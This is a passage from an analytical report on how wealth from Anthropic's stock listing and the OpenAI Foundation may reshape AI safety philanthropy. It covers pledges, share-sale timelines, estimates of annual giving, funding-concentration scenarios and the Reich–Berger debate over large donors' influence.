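Neither METR's policy nor Anthropic's requirement for reviewers covers donors' investments. To close that gap, an evaluator could ask its large donors to disclose any shares in companies it might investigate. It could also refuse grants that a donor might withdraw after an unwelcome finding, or ask for several years' money in advance. Redwood, for example, would be freer to criticise Anthropic if its funder could not take back the current grant in response.

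Coefficient's main donors could do more than any grantee to deal with the Anthropic stake. Once any restrictions on selling after the listing expire, their vehicle could sell the shares and invest in companies unrelated to AI. It would miss any further rise in Anthropic's share price but avoid any fall. If the stake is worth about a fifth as much as the rest of the couple's wealth, a financial adviser might also tell them to sell some of it.

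## Will wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI widen the base of donors?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 multiplied the value of Moskovitz's stake and made many of the company's 5,300 employees rich. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away far more than AI safety has ever received. They could greatly reduce the field's reliance on Good Ventures, but they have not yet given most of the money, and nobody knows how much of it is meant for AI safety.

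### The promises

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to the Associated Press. Transformer estimated it at $37.8 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

Employees can also pledge shares, which the company matches. For people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, the company adds one share for each share they donate, according to terms quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. For earlier employees, it adds three. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that about half the staff take part.

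Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, puts the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion. Those figures assume about $95 a share, and at the offer price they would be $20 billion and $46 billion. The company would add 2.3 shares for every share pledged, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares must come from people on the three-for-one terms.

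The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $71 billion at the offer price, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The plan needs stockholders' approval, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. After the first such rise, the company would be worth about $2.25 trillion and a 7% stake about $158 billion.

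Anthropic will wholly own the fund, a limited liability company, so the shares will stay under its control. The fund can't use them for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic had not disclosed who would govern the fund, who could receive money or when, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The possible uses it gave as examples are large gifts to established nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic is keeping safety research inside the company because it thinks the research also has commercial value. The fund may therefore do little for independent AI safety groups.

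The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, so its wealth does not depend on anyone keeping a pledge. Nan Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued that stake at about $220 billion in May. Olson's October figure of $130 billion is probably out of date, because it corresponds to a valuation of $500 billion for OpenAI, compared with about $850 billion in Ransohoff's essay.

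The foundation also has the power to appoint OpenAI's board. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which works on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Some of the $250 million that Manifund expects from the foundation in 2026 may therefore go to work that other funders would not call AI safety.

### When can the money move?

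Someone can pledge a share years before giving it to charity, and the charity may then wait before selling it or granting the proceeds. Researchers receive money only when the charity makes a grant. The table uses a value of $83 per Anthropic share.

| Source | Promised or held | Known recent transfers | When the holder can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | $112 billion | No published total | Up to 29% of their shares by 17 May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |
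| Employees | $20 billion | $0.8–2.3 billion in August 2026 | 10% on listing day, 35% after the annual results, then under pre-set plans |
| Company match | $46 billion | $2.3 billion in October 2026 | The company gives shares, not cash |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | None outside the company's control | No published timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | Already owns its stake | OpenAI has not listed |

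Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match the shares employees donated in August, and paid it in October with about 28 million shares. Employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on how many were matched three for one. Together the gifts and the match were worth $3–5 billion at the offer price, which is more than the total in Manifund's table for 2026. But they cover every cause, not just AI safety, and much of the money may still be in donor-advised funds.

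Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results in early 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must sell under a plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must also wait 60 days between making the plan and selling.

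MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases of shares on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Investors hold some of these shares, and Mint suggests that current employees must wait for the results.

The founders must wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that they can transfer up to 29% of their holdings, which would be worth about $41 billion at the offer price, after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that comes first. They can transfer the rest after the third-quarter results, or after 365 days. These are the earliest dates they can give, and the pledge does not require them to give then.

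Some of them already had cash from selling shares. In April Anthropic let employees sell at $25.91 a share, and Protos names Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky among the sellers.

### Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year

Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion annually.

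Berger has used a similar figure of about $40 billion. The news site TNW pointed out that this was essentially Ransohoff's model, restated by the organisation likely to benefit most. Berger did not treat the figure as a forecast, and warned that it depended on the value of two volatile companies and that outcomes could vary very widely.

Her estimate of the assets has held up so far. The pledges from Anthropic's founders and employees, with the company's match, were worth about $178 billion at the offer price. With the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion, the total is about $398 billion, even without the Public Benefit Fund.

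How fast the donors will spend is much harder to predict. The table applies several rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion.

| Share given each year | Where the rate comes from | Annual giving |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | OpenAI Foundation in 2026, if it gives the $1 billion it promised | $1.7 billion |
| 1–1.5% | Rich donors in earlier waves, according to Reich | $4–6 billion |
| 5% | Legal minimum for American private foundations | $18.5 billion |
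| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion |
| 15–20% | Donor-advised funds as a group | $56–74 billion |

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who has long criticised large-scale philanthropy, argued for the lower rates in a July debate with Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Wealth advisers were urging Anthropic's staff to use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for paying the money out. The companies that run the funds earn fees on whatever stays in them. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that industry reports put the figure at 15 to 20%, but said the average combines people who empty their accounts quickly with people who leave them untouched.

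Reich also saw a reason why Ransohoff's estimate might be too low. Someone who expects AI to bring either abundance or catastrophe within ten years should want to spend before then. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that AI donors should feel more urgency than earlier ones, although few technology executives had managed to give most of their money away. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), written by a philanthropy consultant, compares the excitement to what earlier surrounded the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds, and predicts that the new money will be less transformative than people think.

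### How much is for AI safety?

Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year covers donations to all causes. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive another $370 million a year, a fifth of the total in Manifund's 2026 table. At 5%, it would receive another $1.85 billion a year, as much as the table's total. There is little evidence for choosing between these percentages.

AI safety will have to compete with many other causes for the money. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, collects proposals for using it, including a large programme to develop vaccines for the world's poorest people. Peter Singer sees a rare opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. One of Anthropic's founders plans to give to a government savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that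 employees' money would probably go to AI safety and to organisations connected with effective altruism, though some of those organisations distribute bed nets or campaign for farm animals.

Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would grow, because Anthropic's donors were individuals who would decide for themselves. He has also said that Coefficient is trying to spend faster now, partly because it expects later donors to fill many of the best funding gaps. The rise in its spending from $409 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion in 2026 may be partly a response to money that has not arrived. If so, the expectation of new wealth has so far increased spending by the field's largest grantmaker.

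### Why the base could widen

If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the matching programme, their pledges plus the match would average about $25 million per person. Early employees presumably have much more and recent ones much less. Someone who gave away 10% of $25 million each year could make $2.5 million in annual grants, twice what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025. One such donor could have met Lightcone's $2 million fundraising goal for 2026.

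A few of these people could therefore sustain a small area that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Even if only one in a hundred employees who take part in matching wanted to support rationalist groups or right-of-centre AI policy, there would be 26 such donors.

The largest holders may not follow Coefficient either. In the July debate, Berger expected "some deference" to Coefficient from the new donors, but "well under 50 percent". He pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation, which held about half the money, would not defer at all.

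Grantees may also have less to fear from a crash than FTX's grantees did. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face clawbacks even if the AI industry collapsed. A collapse would still stop future gifts, and charities that had kept their shares would lose money.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose Wild Animal Initiative funds research on wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. He expected midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role, but thought getting to know donors' advisers might matter more than his contacts with Anthropic employees.

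### One employer and a few advisers

Shorb's experience suggests how thousands of donors could end up making similar choices. Most have demanding jobs and little experience of judging grants. When people learn that someone is about to become very rich, he said, anyone who can find that person's email address will ask for money. An adviser deals with these requests for them.

Transformer named four likely advisers for donors interested in AI safety: Coefficient, Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), an attack on effective altruism, predicts that a small group of such organisations will become very powerful very quickly. The prediction has some support outside the article, since Coefficient and Longview already moved most of the money in Manifund's table.

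The donors may also agree with each other before any adviser speaks to them. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes many of Anthropic's newly rich employees as effective altruists or at least curious about the movement. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. These employees are a tiny part of Anthropic's staff, but they may be unusually likely to give to AI safety.

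Even donors with very different views depend on the same share price. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%. This reduced the value of the founders' pledge by about $31 billion, or 17 times the field's expected funding for 2026. Moskovitz and Tallinn have also invested in Anthropic, so the new donors would steady the field's income less than one would expect from their number.

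### Would they fund their companies' critics?

As with Moskovitz's stake, a campaign that slowed Anthropic could reduce what its employees have to give. Transformer quotes a prediction from the EA Forum that donors inside the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It names PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable as groups that probably won't get much of the money.

The founders can give away shares without losing control of Anthropic, so doing so will not remove their conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the listing, describes a structure in which a company the founders own will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, whatever happens to their other shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and he read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down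 unless the rest of the industry did. A group that sought the founders' money to campaign for Anthropic to stop on its own would be asking them to fund opposition to their own policy.

Employees are less predictable. More than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than funding a campaign, but it shows that many employees don't simply want whatever would raise the share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. People who left over such disagreements may still own shares, and they may be freer than current employees because they no longer need to get on with Anthropic's managers.

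Donations from employees could also complicate outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that many of the company's staff were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might serve as reviewers.

A nonprofit that receives cash from an Anthropic engineer owns no part of Anthropic, so it could probably satisfy the rule. It might still hesitate to publish a report that would anger its donors or reduce what they could give. If it held donated shares, it would have a direct financial interest in the company. The matching programme makes gifts of shares attractive, since an employee who sells first and donates the cash would presumably lose the match. A donor-advised fund could accept the shares, sell them and pass on the cash. The nonprofit would then own no shares, but it would still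 depend on donations from the company's staff.

METR's limits on donors still allow some employees of AI companies to give. A stricter rule would make METR turn away more money as Anthropic's staff became a larger share of the field's donors.

### Hundreds of donors or one bloc?

If Anthropic's founders and employees gave $1 billion a year to AI safety, the total in Manifund's 2026 table would rise from $1.85 billion to $2.85 billion. That $1 billion would be about 6% of their giving to all causes if they spent 10% of their promised $178 billion each year. The effect on the concentration of funding would depend on how the donors decided what to fund.

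If 200 people gave $5 million each and chose independently where to give, each would supply less than 0.2% of the money, and together they would lower the concentration index by shrinking every other funder's share. If they all made the same choices, they would count as one funder with 35% of the money. The table also shows the results for $3 billion, which assume 600 donors of $5 million each when donors choose independently.

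| How the new donors choose | Index with $1 billion | Effective funders | Index with $3 billion | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new money | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Independently | 0.14 | 7.2 | 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Half the money follows Coefficient, the rest is independent | 0.29 | 3.4 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| As one bloc | 0.26 | 3.8 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| All the money follows Coefficient | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.5 |

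A bloc makes the field less concentrated only while it is fairly small. If T is the existing total, H is the existing index and S is what the bloc gives, the new index is:

(H × T² + S²) / (T + S)²

This is higher than H whenever S is more than 2HT / (1 − H). With Manifund's 2026 figures, the threshold is about $1.8 billion, only a tenth of what Anthropic's founders and employees would give to all causes at Ransohoff's rate. A new bloc larger than that would leave the field more concentrated than before, with Anthropic's donors replacing Coefficient as the largest source.

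The most realistic row depends on the risk. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, even independent donors would all have to cut back together, so treating them as a bloc is the better guide to that risk. For the choice of grants, Berger expects deference to Coefficient to be well below half, which suggests somewhere between the second and third rows, unless donors who don't follow Coefficient still follow each other. If Good Ventures withdrew, an extra $1 billion would more than double what remained, however the donors chose their grants.

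The scenario may exaggerate how much money would be new, because some of Anthropic's staff may already give through Longview or other organisations in the table. The calculation also treats the OpenAI Foundation as separate from Anthropic's donors. If they were counted as one funder because all their money depends on AI companies, the extra $1 billion would leave the effective number of funders almost unchanged, at 3.1.

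### Reich's objection and Berger's reply

Even 200 independent donors would not satisfy Reich, because they would still be rich people using private wealth to influence public life. He thinks a democracy should scrutinise this power instead of being grateful for it. He argues that philanthropy can earn legitimacy when donors pay for long experiments and then ask voters or legislators to adopt the ones that succeed. He sees more danger when donors try to change government policy, which is the purpose of many AI safety grants.

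Berger sees a large gift as similar to a small one, since both express a person's idea of how to improve the world. He adds that donors can help people whom markets and voters neglect, such as a child abroad who needs a malaria vaccine and can't vote in an American election. Reich does not accept that wanting to express their values entitles anyone to a tax subsidy.

Berger's reply is weaker for AI policy than for malaria, because many of the people American AI laws would protect or restrict can vote in American elections. Donors could therefore seek their approval in the way Reich wants. The reply is stronger for technical research into unlikely disasters, which companies and governments may both neglect.

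Reich's practical advice, however, would make grant decisions more concentrated. He has found that rich technology donors want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient lets them do all three, so he hopes many will do so. (Asterisk, which hosted the debate, receives funding from Coefficient.) If Anthropic's AI safety donors all took that advice and chose Coefficient, the field could have thousands of donors and still have grant decisions at least as concentrated as if it had two equal funders.
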